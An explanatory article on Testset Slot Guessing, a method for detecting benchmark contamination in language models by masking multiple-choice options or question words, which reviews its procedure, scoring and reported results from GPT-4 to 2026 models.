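# Testset Slot Guessing (TS-Guessing): testing for benchmark contamination by masking answer options or words

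## What the test asks of a model and how to run it

Testset Slot Guessing (TS-Guessing) tests whether a language model was trained on a benchmark's questions. The tester hides part of a published question, asks the model to fill the gap, and compares the guess with the original text.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which researchers use to measure and rank models. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has thousands of multiple-choice questions from 57 academic and professional subjects. TruthfulQA checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Both are public, and developers train models on text from the public web, so a model's training data can include a benchmark's test items or close variants of them. This is called benchmark contamination. A contaminated model can answer from memory, and its score then overstates how well it handles new questions.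 *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) measured this effect by deliberately training ten models on test questions. Three passes over the MMLU items raised accuracy on MMLU by 4 to 19 percentage points, and three passes over the TruthfulQA items raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 13 to 54 points.

Anyone who can send a model a prompt and read the reply can run TS-Guessing. It doesn't require searching the training data for copied questions, which a developer can do but outsiders usually cannot. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* points out that the makers of GPT-4 and Claude 3 disclosed nothing about their training sets.

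TS-Guessing assumes that a capable model can work out the right answer to a question it has never seen, but not the exact wording of a wrong answer, because the question's writer picked that error from a great many possible ones. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) state in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* that a model cannot deduce the wording of a distractor (a wrong option in a multiple-choice question) from the question or the correct answer, so a model that reproduces it has probably memorized the item. This is convincing for a long or odd distractor but much less so for a predictable one, so several steps of the procedure are meant to exclude predictable distractors.

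Deng, Zhao and colleagues introduced the test on MMLU and TruthfulQA in *Benchmark Probing* (2023), a poster at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Their longer paper, *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, covers four more benchmarks. It came out as a preprint in November 2023 and at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in June 2024.

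Definitions of contamination differ on which training stages count and how close a variant must be to the original. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) limits the term to pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns from raw text. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, include later fine-tuning, and they point to blog posts, teaching materials and written-up solutions that carry benchmark questions into training data in altered form. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) cites researchers who count even a synonym swap or a translation as contamination. TS-Guessing checks whether a model can restore specific wording, so it is best at catching close copies. A model that learned MMLU from a Chinese translation is contaminated by the wider definition but may still fail to restore a single English distractor. *Benchmark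 Contamination* (2026) adds a type that arises during a test run rather than training. TS-Guessing does not test for that type, but a model with web access could look up the hidden text, so the tester should switch that access off.

### Hide an option or hide a word

The tester starts by choosing between two settings. Option masking, which Deng and colleagues call the "Question-Multichoice" setting, replaces one distractor with the marker [MASK] and leaves everything else in place. In their notation the model receives

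T = Concat(Q, a_c, a_w1, a_w2, a_mask)

where Q is the question, a_c the correct answer, a_w1 and a_w2 the two distractors still visible, and a_mask the hidden one. The tester never hides the correct answer, since a model could restore it by solving the question.

Word masking, the "Question-based" setting of TS-Guessing, hides one key word of the question. One function picks the key word, k = f_keyword(q), and another replaces it with [MASK], q′ = g(q, k, [MASK]). Kent Chang and colleagues had already used a similar gap-filling task to test what models had memorized from books.

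Word masking turns the TruthfulQA question "Where did fortune cookies originate?" into "Where did [MASK] cookies originate?" Deng and colleagues note that "sweet", "yellow", "chocolate chip" or "snickerdoodle" could fill the gap, but they expect a model that has read the benchmark to be more likely to guess "fortune". Their example of option masking uses the MMLU question "Which is not a nonstate actor that poses a threat to the United States?", whose correct answer is D, "China". When they hid option C, ChatGPT restored it as "Drug traffickers".

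Both examples are weaker evidence of contamination than they seem. A model could guess "fortune" without having seen the test, because the fortune cookie is the most famous of the few cookies whose origin people ask about. The correct answer to the MMLU question is the exception, so the wrong options are all true examples of nonstate threats, which a well-informed model can also list without having seen the test. The list of possible wrong options is fairly short for this question, although Deng and colleagues argue that such lists may be endless. The exact wording is still hard to guess ("traffickers" rather than "cartels" or "smugglers").

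Option masking is generally harder for a model than word masking, because an option can be more than eight words long, while word masking hides only one word of a sentence. Option masking also works only on multiple-choice questions whose correct answers the tester knows. Deng and colleagues had to use the development sets of HellaSwag, WinoGrande and PIQA because the test answers for these benchmarks are not public. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* left out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because its questions are open-ended.

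Word masking does not have these limits. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) applied it to four psychological questionnaires, which have no wrong answers to hide. Reddy M and Karmakar ran both settings on 513 MMLU questions and flagged a question if either one succeeded. That rule misses less contamination but gives each model two chances at a lucky guess. Testers can run both settings with LLMSanitize, a Python library on PyPI.

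### Filter the items

Before masking anything, Deng and colleagues remove items that give the hidden text away. From the multiple-choice sets other than TruthfulQA, they drop items whose only options are "yes" and "no" or "true" and "false", and items made up of mathematical symbols or similarly simple expressions. A model that sees "yes" can fill in "no" without having memorized the item.

Deng and colleagues also drop items in which two options are too similar, since a model could then copy a visible option with a small change. They measure similarity with ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap of two texts from 0 to 1. The score is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has L words and the texts have m and n words, precision is L/m, recall is L/n, and their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is 2L/(m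 + n). They remove an item if any two of its options score above 0.65, a threshold they chose after trial runs.

Another MMLU item in the paper, on how rubella harms a foetus, shows how similar two options can be while staying below the limit. One option reads "By crossing the placenta early in pregnancy and infecting the foetus" (11 words). A second, 16 words long, gives the cause as a raised temperature in the mother and an abnormal immune reaction to the foetus. Their longest shared sequence is "by, the, and, the, foetus", so the score is 2 × 5/(11 + 16), or 0.37. This is far below the limit, even though four of the five shared words are function words.

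For TruthfulQA, Deng and colleagues also drop questions of four words or fewer and the whole "Indexical Error" category, which contains questions to the model about itself, such as "Who are you?" and "Are you conscious?" Such questions have no obvious key word to hide. The fortune-cookie question has five words, so it stays in. As they describe the procedure, the 0.65 limit does not apply to TruthfulQA, where options often repeat much of the question and of each other. Overlap scores on that benchmark therefore have a higher baseline.

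Later users changed the filters in opposite directions. Reddy M and Karmakar drew nine questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and probed all 513, so items of the kind that Deng and colleagues throw out could remain. The sample represents the benchmark as people use it, but some of the correct guesses will be easy ones. Islam and colleagues kept only problems whose options are numbers, mathematical expressions or phrases of at most five words, because a model may have memorized a long sentence and still return it with one word changed, which a strict comparison would count as a failure. This is less likely with short options such as "40%" or "drug traffickers".

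A drawback of Islam and colleagues' rule is that it allows numerical options, which the 2023 protocol tries to avoid. If the visible options are 10, 20 and 30, a model may guess 40 from the pattern. Islam and colleagues suspect something similar, because models restored a small share of the options even in questions the team had newly generated. A tester who follows their rule should probably report numerical and verbal options separately.

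### Pick the distractor or the key word

For option masking, the 2023 paper specifies only that the tester chooses one wrong answer. Islam and colleagues choose it at random, which is better because a tester who uses their own judgement may favour wrong answers that look memorable or impossible to guess.

Word masking needs more care because the result depends heavily on which word is masked. Deng and colleagues give ChatGPT five worked examples and ask it to pick the most informative word in the question. They then use the Stanford part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels each word's grammatical role, to check that the word is a noun, adjective or verb. In the fortune-cookie question, the chosen word is "fortune", a noun.

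Reddy M and Karmakar instead hide the longest word that has at least five letters and is not a stopword (a very common word such as "which" or "about"). Anyone can repeat this mechanical rule exactly, without relying on a chatbot whose behaviour changes between versions. But the longest word is often not the most informative. In the fortune-cookie question, the rule would hide "originate" and produce "Where did fortune cookies [MASK]?", which most English speakers could complete at once.

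Han and colleagues had a psychology expert mark the key word of every questionnaire item, for example "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved". Three more people then marked the items independently. Agreement among the four, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level), ranged from 0.75 to 0.92 across the questionnaires. This is the most defensible of the procedures and suits a questionnaire of about forty items, but it would be expensive for the thousands of questions in MMLU.

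### Write the prompt

In their short option-masking prompt, Deng and colleagues ask the model to fill the gap in option A "based on your benchmark knowledge". They add a "crucial rule" that the answer must differ from the other options, because a model that can't fill the gap otherwise tends to repeat a visible option. The prompt then lists the question and the options and ends with a request for the answer only.

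This prompt doesn't label the correct answer or say that the missing option is a wrong one. That omission seems to matter, because Deng and colleagues tried several other open models and found that most gave the correct answer however the instruction was framed. They suggest adding worked examples to the prompt. Reddy M and Karmakar address the problem more directly by labeling the correct answer and asking for the original text of the masked wrong option. With the task explained this way, a miss is less likely to come from misunderstanding the instruction, so a low score is easier to interpret. The label may also help a model that has never seen the item, since it is easier to invent a suitable wrong option when the correct answer is known.

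Islam and colleagues show the model the question and only the options before the masked one. In the item on nonstate actors, with C masked, the model would see A and B but not "China". This matches the left-to-right order in which language models process text in training, and it removes clues that the later options might give. It also makes the items uneven, because the model sees three options when D is masked but none when A is. If the correct answer comes after the masked option, it is hidden too, and the model may well give it as its guess. When the distractor to mask is chosen at random, these differences average out over a large benchmark, but they still make the result for any single item harder to interpret.

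Word masking can include hints. Each TruthfulQA entry has a type, a category and the web address of a source, as well as its question and answers. Deng and colleagues ran the test without hints and then with each of these three added to the prompt in turn. A model that had memorized the file should find the hidden word more easily when it sees the data stored next to it, and hit rates did rise most with the web address. But the text of the address could explain some of that rise more simply. Much of TruthfulQA draws on Wikipedia, whose addresses contain the article's title, so the address of an article on fortune cookies would give the model the word it has to guess. MMLU has only questions and options, so Deng and colleagues gave no hints there.

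A hint is safer if it cannot contain the answer. *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions, gave models the first 35% of a question and asked for the rest, with and without the exam's name and year as a hint. This test differs from TS-Guessing, but the same kind of hint would work for word masking in any benchmark whose questions come from dated exams.

### Score the guess

Deng and colleagues score option masking in two ways. Exact match (EM) counts a guess only if it equals the hidden text, while ROUGE-L F1, also used in the filtering step, gives partial credit. Both give the same score for a single hidden word, so word masking needs only EM. If the hidden word is "fortune", guessing "fortune" is a hit and guessing "Chinese" is a miss. The tester should decide beforehand whether differences in capitalization or a final full stop affect a match.

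Reddy M and Karmakar report EM for options too, but in their main measure a guess is a hit if at least half of the words overlap. The table applies these rules to some possible guesses for "Drug traffickers", counting overlap as the share of the hidden words that the guess restores.

| Guess | EM | ROUGE-L F1 | At least half the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug traffickers | 1 | 1.00 | hit |
| International drug traffickers | 0 | 0.80 | hit |
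| Drug cartels | 0 | 0.50 | hit |
| Arms dealers | 0 | 0.00 | miss |

The second guess is a reason to use partial matching, because a model that reproduces the option with an extra word has still memorized it, but EM scores the guess as a miss. The third is a reason against it, because a model with general knowledge of the subject would write "Drug cartels" without having been trained on the question. A single shared word is enough for a hit when options are short, and words like "by", "the" and "and" can supply much of the overlap when they are long. EM is the safer basis for claiming contamination, while partial scores are more useful for deciding where to look further.

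*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* uses the average score to judge contamination across a whole benchmark. The researchers needed clean models to contaminate on purpose, so they ran option masking on 14 candidates and counted a model as already contaminated if its ROUGE-L F1 for a benchmark exceeded 0.4. Very different results can produce the same average. A model that restores 45% of the options word for word and fails completely on the rest scores 0.45, and so does a model that gets a little under half the words right every time. The first has almost certainly seen part of the benchmark, while the second may only be good at imitating the style of its options. Researchers who use a cut-off on the average should also publish the spread of item scores.

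Replies also vary from one run to the next. Han and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, to 0.7, ran every test three times, and reported the average share of exact matches with a 95% confidence interval. GPT-5's success rate was 0.79 ± 0.10, so a small gap between two models on a short questionnaire means little. Repeating the test can't measure the guess rate, which is the share of items a model would get right if it had never seen them. Han and colleagues found no well-defined way to estimate this rate for key words.

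## What the test has reported, from GPT-4 to the models of 2026

In 2023, Deng and colleagues ran option masking on four models and six benchmarks. GPT-4 reproduced 57% of the hidden MMLU options word for word. The only other result close to that was ChatGPT's (then GPT-3.5-turbo), also on MMLU. The table gives the share of exact matches.

| Benchmark | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | LLaMa 2-13B | Mistral-7B |
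|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52% | 57% | 0% | 1% |
| TruthfulQA | 12% | 10% | 2% | 15% |
| WinoGrande | 9% | 12% | 1% | 3% |
| OpenbookQA | 1% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| HellaSwag | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| PIQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Deng and colleagues attribute the 57% score to GPT-4 in the abstract and results table, but to ChatGPT in the introduction, discussion and conclusion. The references to ChatGPT appear to be a mistake.

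Some of the low rates may have little to do with exposure. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short scene, and PIQA asks which of two methods works for an everyday physical task. Their options are often whole clauses or sentences, which are hard to restore exactly. But length can't fully explain the low rates, because GPT-4 also did badly on ROUGE-L, which counts partial matches. It averaged 0.12 on HellaSwag and 0.17 on PIQA, compared with 0.67 on MMLU.

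Each WinoGrande item is a sentence with a blank, and the two options are normally people or things mentioned in the sentence. A model shown one option can therefore find the hidden one in the sentence, yet GPT-4 restored only 12% of the hidden options. Lack of exposure to the benchmark can hardly explain such a low rate. The models probably misunderstood the prompt, so a low rate in this table is poor evidence that a benchmark is uncontaminated.

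Mistral-7B scored higher than GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, with 15% exact matches and an average ROUGE-L of 0.61 against GPT-4's 0.43. TruthfulQA's wrong options are popular misconceptions, which a model can learn elsewhere on the web. The result still suggests that Mistral-7B could follow the instructions, which makes its 1% on MMLU more informative than LLaMa 2-13B's 0%.

GPT-4 did only slightly better than ChatGPT, and Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that the test depends little on reasoning ability. But both models come from OpenAI and probably share much of their training data, and the open models in the comparison were far weaker, so subject knowledge could still explain part of the gap on MMLU.

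In the 2023 paper, Deng and colleagues also ran a second, independent check. They searched the Pile and C4, two open text collections that developers have used to train many models, for each question together with its correct answer. ChatGPT then rated how close the retrieved passages were in meaning to the benchmark item, on a seven-point scale. TruthfulQA had the highest ratings (4.7 for the Pile and 4.2 for C4), while MMLU had 2.6 and 2.4. The search therefore suggested that TruthfulQA was the most exposed benchmark, whereas option masking suggested MMLU. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the web pages behind TruthfulQA contain the facts but not necessarily the benchmark's wrong options. Also, no one outside OpenAI knows how closely GPT-4's training data resembled the two collections.

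### Word masking and the web-address hint

On TruthfulQA, GPT-4 guessed the masked word 17% of the time, ChatGPT 16%, Anthropic's Claude-2 23%, and its Claude-instant-1 22%. Adding the question's type or category to the prompt changed no model's rate by more than three percentage points, and some rates fell. Adding the source's web address raised GPT-4's rate from 17% to 29%, Claude-2's from 23% to 37%, and Claude-instant-1's from 22% to 42%.

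That pattern suggests that the address may give away the hidden word. A tester could check this by dropping every item whose address contains the word. If the rise disappeared, the models had been copying the word from the address rather than remembering it.

The rates without hints are also ambiguous. OpenAI stated that its training data ended in September 2021, before the conference version of TruthfulQA came out in May 2022. Deng and colleagues suggest that a recent benchmark can still be contaminated through the older pages it draws on. But if the questions were not in ChatGPT's training data, its 16% may just be how often it can guess the masked word on this benchmark.

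### What fine-tuning on the test set showed

Deng and colleagues tested whether the method responds to contamination by fine-tuning ChatGPT on MMLU's test set and repeating both settings on the same filtered items. The exact-match rate rose to nearly 100% in both, so TS-Guessing is sensitive to heavy, recent exposure. The jump from 52% also implies that the original ChatGPT had learned the test set much less thoroughly than it could have.

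The experiment doesn't provide a rate for a model with no exposure, because it started with a version of ChatGPT already suspected of contamination. It also doesn't cover light exposure, such as a few copies of a question in a large pre-training dataset, which might improve a model's answers without letting it restore any option exactly. Fine-tuning on half of the test set and probing the other half would have been more informative. A rise on the unused half would have come from learning how MMLU's writers phrase wrong options, one of the effects testers need to separate from memorization.

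Deng and colleagues also checked whether models do better on the questions whose options they can restore. They computed Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, between the ROUGE-L score of the guess and performance on the question. The correlation was 0.279 for GPT-4 and 0.234 for ChatGPT on MMLU, and −0.158 and −0.128 respectively on TruthfulQA.

Contamination should produce a positive correlation, because a model that has memorized an item knows both its answer and its wrong options. But so should ordinary knowledge, because a model that understands a subject well answers more questions correctly and can also think of the wrong options an examiner would write. The correlation of 0.279 is also weak, accounting for about 8% of the variation in ranks. The negative values on TruthfulQA may come from the benchmark's design, because a model that readily produces a popular misconception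 is good at restoring the hidden option and likely to get the question wrong. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the limits of word-overlap scores and that the training methods of closed models are unknown.

### The March 2026 audit

Reddy M and Karmakar tested six newer models on their 513 MMLU questions, using 6,156 prompts in total. The last column of the table gives the share of questions on which a model succeeded in either setting. Getting half of an option's words right counted as success.

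| Model | Option, at least half | Option, exact | Word, exact | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 15.6% | 62.1% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.6% | 15.0% | 50.0% | 66.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 76.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.5% | 19.9% | 60.0% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.0% | 13.1% | 54.3% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 42.7% | 21.4% | 57.8% | 73.7% |
| Average | 45.8% | 14.2% | 47.4% | 72.5% |

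The data don't support the conclusion they draw from the last column, that leading models have memorized the vast majority of the sampled questions. The average is only 14.2% on the strictest measure, exact options, and the headline figure of 72.5% comes from combining two much more lenient criteria.

The audit also included no unseen questions, so nobody knows how often it would have flagged these models on material they had never read. Reddy M and Karmakar instead assume baselines of about 0% for exact options, 5% for partial options and 0.002% for words. The last figure is 1 in 50,000, the chance of picking the right word at random from a vocabulary. But language models use the rest of the sentence, which often makes the hidden word easy to guess.

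Results from a related test show how wrong such assumptions can be. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, gave seven open models the first part of a mathematics problem and checked whether they reproduced the rest. Some of the problems came from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics contest held after all seven models had been released. Given 80% of the text, the models completed 6.2% of these problems exactly, and each model completed at least one. Many AIME problems end in a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can predict without having seen the problem. Word masking hides only one word and shows the text on both sides, so the rate of correct guesses on unseen problems is probably even higher.

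The published percentages allow another check on the audit. A model that has memorized whole items should tend to succeed at both tasks on the same questions. GPT-4o succeeded at both on 37.6 + 62.1 − 72.9, or 26.8%, of questions. If success at one task were unrelated to success at the other, the expected share would be 0.376 × 0.621, or 23.3%. The overlap is therefore only 3.5 points above chance, and for the other models except DeepSeek-R1 the excess is between one and three points. Some questions may have appeared in the training data without their options, which would weaken the link. Even so, widespread memorization of complete items should produce a larger overlap.

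Reddy M and Karmakar cite a web search as support, which found 13.8% of the same 513 questions online together with their answers. The search and the partial option matches rank MMLU's four subject groups in the same order, with science and technology first (18.1% by search, 55.9% by option masking). Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that the models have memorized far more than a web search can find. Lucky guesses could explain the difference just as well. Science questions have many short options that share a unit or symbol, so a model that guesses "30 m/s" when the hidden option is "20 m/s" has restored half of the words. Agreement between four group averages is also weak evidence, since both methods covered the same questions and their results could have been compared question by question.

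### DeepSeek-R1's odd results

DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, had by far the highest rate of partial option matches in the table (76.6%), but it restored none of the options exactly and none of the 513 hidden words. Reddy M and Karmakar call this "distributed memorization", meaning that the model stored the ideas behind MMLU's questions but not their wording. They use it to explain R1's accuracy of 29.2% on a separate sample of 100 MMLU questions, where random choice would give 25%.

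A misreading of R1's output would explain the same numbers more simply. If the scoring program compared R1's whole reply, including its reasoning, with the hidden text, no reply could match exactly. If the program measured overlap as the share of hidden words that appear in the reply, a long reply would also quite often contain half of them by accident. A limit on reply length could have cut R1 off before it answered, which would push its accuracy towards chance. Only the raw replies could confirm this explanation, but the other evidence favours it.

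The developer's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports an MMLU score of 90.8% for the model, about 62 points above the audit's figure. Some difference is expected, because the audit drew its sample from six subjects, including professional law and moral scenarios. Other models also scored lower in the audit than in *DeepSeek-R1*, but by much less. GPT-4o scored 58.8% in the audit and 87.2% in the paper, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 67.7% and 88.5%. The audit's set-up or choice of questions seems to have lowered every model's score, and R1's the most.

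R1's low score on the missing words is even harder to attribute to memory. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same base model, so they share their pre-training data, and V3 restored 60% of the words. A model can guess many of those words from context without remembering MMLU, so even one that stored only the ideas behind the questions should restore them. The R1 row is best left out until someone has inspected the replies. Without it, the average rises to 17.0% for exact options and 56.8% for words, while the flag rate hardly changes, at 71.7%.

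### New questions against old ones

Islam and colleagues did include unseen questions in their study of May 2026. Their framework, FLAME, uses language models to write multiple-choice questions from textbooks. It produced 1,854 questions on machine learning, corporate finance and personal finance. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with option masking on these questions and on three existing benchmarks: the machine-learning part of MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU) and two finance benchmarks, xFinBench and BizBench.

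All three restored far fewer options on the new questions than on the old benchmarks. Islam and colleagues chart the rates and describe those on the new questions as "substantially lower", though not zero. They suggest the models may have seen the old benchmarks in pre-training. This comparison is better evidence than the audit, because the models could restore options in newly written questions only by guessing.

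Two of the tested models helped produce the new questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, and Claude Opus 4.6 checked and sometimes repaired them. A model asked to invent a plausible error may well invent the same one again, which would raise its rate on the new questions. The true gap for these two models may therefore be larger than the reported one. GPT-5.4 took no part in writing the questions, so its result is the least likely to have this bias.

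The format of the new questions could have the same effect. Their fifth option is always "None of the above", which is short enough to pass the five-word filter. Unless the team left it out of the random draw, it was hidden in about a quarter of the new questions where it was a wrong answer. A model given four candidate answers followed by a gap can easily guess the missing phrase. This may be the kind of pattern that Islam and colleagues suspect is behind the remaining hits.

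Other differences between the old and new questions could exaggerate the gap. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so a model often sees a long series before the hidden one and can continue it. Each wrong answer in the new questions comes from a specific mistake in a chain of reasoning, which is hard to guess without making the same mistake. So the old benchmarks might have shown higher rates even if no model had read them. The MMLU-Pro part also had only 85 questions before filtering, and even with all 85, a rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about ten points either way. The study makes exposure to the older benchmarks plausible, but the gap in rates doesn't measure how much there was.

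### Why the rates do not form a trend

The three studies can suggest either a rise or a fall in contamination, depending on which models are compared. On exact MMLU options, OpenAI's models fell steeply, from 57% for GPT-4 in 2023 to 15.6% for GPT-4o in 2026. Over the same period, Meta's models rose from 0% for LLaMa 2-13B to 13.1% for Llama-3.3-70B. The audit's 72.5% is not evidence of a rise from GPT-4's 57%, because it is a combined flag and the 57% counts only exact matches.

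The studies differ in almost everything that affects the rate, including their benchmarks, filters and prompts. No model appears in more than one study, so the rates cannot be compared directly across studies.

GPT-4o restored far fewer options in the audit than GPT-4 had in 2023, even though the audit's unfiltered items and labeled answers should both have made guessing easier. If general knowledge and good guessing were enough to reach GPT-4's 57%, a newer model should have come closer. This makes it more likely that GPT-4 had memorized part of MMLU, but the two tests used different prompts and samples, so no firm conclusion is possible.

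Nobody appears to have published a TS-Guessing run on a model released since May 2026. Some researchers who test newer models check for contamination by date instead. In *Puzzling-Bench*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave puzzles from an online forum to nine models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and recorded when each puzzle was posted. Their collection includes 254 puzzles from May and June 2026, which is after the training data ends for six of the models, but not for Claude Opus 5.5, whose data runs into June. They consider the check useful but not decisive, because only 56 of these puzzles were in their main evaluation set and newer puzzles may be harder or easier than old ones.

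## How hits and misses can mislead, and which controls help

A hit shows only that the model produced the hidden text. The model may have memorized it from the benchmark, but it may also have inferred it from the visible text or from how people write exam questions, or learned it from a web page that the question's writer used. How often hits come from these other sources depends on the subject, and none of the studies above measured it for MMLU.

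### How a model can guess the hidden text

In school arithmetic, a wrong option often comes from a common mistake, so anyone who knows the mistake can reproduce the option. Feng, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Automated Distractor Generation for Math Multiple-choice Questions via Large Language Models*, asked models to write three wrong options for questions aimed at pupils aged 10 to 13, then compared them with the three original ones. Given the question, the correct answer and an explanation of it, GPT-4 matched 30% of the originals exactly. ChatGPT matched 39% when it also saw three similar questions with their options, but only 24% when the three examples were random. Seeing how question writers handle similar problems evidently helps, and a model that has read many practice exams has seen many such examples.

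The correct answer is also a strong clue to the masked option. In a simpler version of the prompt, adding the correct answer raised ChatGPT's matches from 21% to 34%. Option masking normally leaves that answer visible, and Reddy M and Karmakar also label it as correct.

These percentages are not guess rates for TS-Guessing, because the models had three attempts at each question and the 2023 filters remove most numerical options. But Islam and colleagues keep numerical options, so common arithmetic mistakes could explain some of the hits on their finance benchmarks and newly written questions.

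Factual questions at university level seem much harder to guess. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) gave five open models questions and correct answers from private biopsychology and immunopharmacology exams and asked for distractors. Most of the models' distractors differed from those in the exams, although they resembled one another. MMLU includes both elementary mathematics and specialist university subjects, so its guess rate probably varies widely by subject.

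For word masking, the risk of a misleading hit depends on how easily the hidden word can be inferred from the rest of the sentence. In *Speak, Memory* (2023), an earlier gap-filling study of books, Chang and colleagues tried to keep this risk low by hiding the only name in passages of 40 to 60 tokens (words or parts of words). Knowing English well is little help in guessing a character's name. Benchmark questions rarely contain a word this hard to infer, because they are short and their key word is usually related to the subject.

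A model may also know the source of a question, such as the Wikipedia article behind a TruthfulQA item, without having seen the question itself. Deng and colleagues treat this as possible contamination. But the article is not a close variant of the question, and a model that knows what the article contains should score well on a knowledge benchmark.

### What the guess rate does to a result

Suppose a model remembers a share c of the items and always restores their hidden text. On the remaining items it guesses correctly at the rate g. The observed hit rate r is then

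r = c + (1 − c)g

and solving for c gives

c = (r − g)/(1 − g)

If g, the chance that GPT-4 correctly guesses an item it doesn't remember, is zero, its 57% on MMLU means it remembered 57% of the items. If g is 20%, the share it remembered, c, is 0.37/0.80, or 46%. If g is 40%, c is 0.17/0.60, or 28%.

The calculation assumes that the model restores every item it remembers. If it restores only a share h of them, c becomes (r − g)/(h − g). With g at 20% and h at 80%, the same 57% would mean that GPT-4 remembered 62% of the items. ChatGPT's fine-tuning result suggests that h is close to 1 after heavy exposure, but h is probably much lower after light exposure. The simpler formula therefore gives a minimum for c, if the tester has the right g.

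If a few wrong options are far more likely than the rest, g may not be small, even though the possible wrong options may be endless, as Deng and colleagues argue. Their filters lower g by removing the easiest items, but leave in questions like the one on nonstate actors.

Their other argument is that the gap between GPT-4 and ChatGPT is small. This is evidence against a guess rate that rises steeply with reasoning ability, but not against a guess rate that is similar in both models. Imitating an examiner's wrong answers may depend more on familiarity with exams than on reasoning, and both models had presumably read many exams.

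The 2026 audit gives a rough upper limit on g, the guess rate. A model's hit rate cannot be lower than its guess rate, so none of the audit's six models guessed correctly more than 21.4% of the time, the highest hit rate for exact options. If GPT-4 was no better at guessing than they were, it remembered at least (0.57 − 0.214)/0.786, or 45%, of the items in the 2023 test. However, the limit is too low if the prompt confused the newer models.

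### Anand's audit of a related test

Anand's audit of partial-prompt completion, a related test in which a model continues a problem from its opening words, comes closest to measuring lucky guesses directly. Besides AIME problems, Anand gave the seven models MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, and cut each problem after 40%, 60% or 80% of its words. The main measure flagged a problem if the continuation had a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.75 against the original ending. The table shows the share of problems flagged when 60% of the problem was visible, by the length of the missing text, for the larger model in each of the four families.

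| Model | Up to 8 words left | 9–14 words | 15–24 words | 25 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.5% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 5.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 15.7% | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 17.4% | 8.0% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 11.8% | 9.3% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

This pattern alone doesn't prove that the models were guessing, because a long ending is also harder to recall accurately. The controls, 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME contests, provide stronger evidence. With 40% or 60% of the text visible, no model completed any of them exactly. With 80% visible, the models completed 8.6% exactly (95% interval 6.3% to 11.6%). The ROUGE-L rule was worse, flagging 2.1% of the controls at 60% and 13.1% at 80%.

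Three of the models may have seen the 2025 problems, but that cannot explain the 6.2% on just the 2026 problems. The intervals are probably too narrow because they treat the 420 model-problem pairs as independent, when an ending that is easy for one model is easy for the others too.

Stock phrases, such as "Express your answer as a common fraction", explained 21% of the flags on MATH-500, whereas Anand had expected at least 30%. More often, a problem's own opening determined its ending, for example when the last words repeated a quantity defined earlier. Removing stock phrases from a benchmark would therefore leave most of the guessable items.

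Anand's percentages don't carry over directly to TS-Guessing, because the preceding text constrains a wrong option less than it does the continuation of a sentence. But the hidden text in TS-Guessing is usually short, and Anand found most of the flags in short text.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, found a similar effect of length outside mathematics. They prompted OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, with the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued them word for word. They used 5,000 passages from the training data and 5,000 from entries dated after it ended.

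| Length of continuation | Passages in the training data | Later passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The model would therefore achieve about a quarter of the 10-token rate (1.84/7.54) without having seen the passages. Ten tokens are about seven English words, which is longer than many multiple-choice options. Cooper similarly argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) that five-word matches are too short to show memorization. Islam and colleagues allow phrases of up to five words as options.

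### How a contaminated model can miss

Some models never attempt the task. When Deng and colleagues ran the test, some open models gave the correct answer instead of guessing the masked option, perhaps because they had overfitted to multiple-choice tests. Testers should count such replies separately. If a model repeats a visible option on 150 of 200 items and guesses 10 of the other 50 correctly, its hit rate is 5% overall but 20% of its real attempts.

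Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) show in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* that a masked-option test can miss contamination even when a model has been trained on the test set. They trained LLaMA3-8B on MMLU's test set until its accuracy rose from 64% to 98%. They then hid one of the four options in each question, asked the model to supply it, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the reply had the same meaning. The contaminated model succeeded on 4.8% of the questions, compared with 8.2% for the original model. Qwen1.5-7B's success rate rose only from 1.3% to 5.6%, although its accuracy also reached 98% after training.

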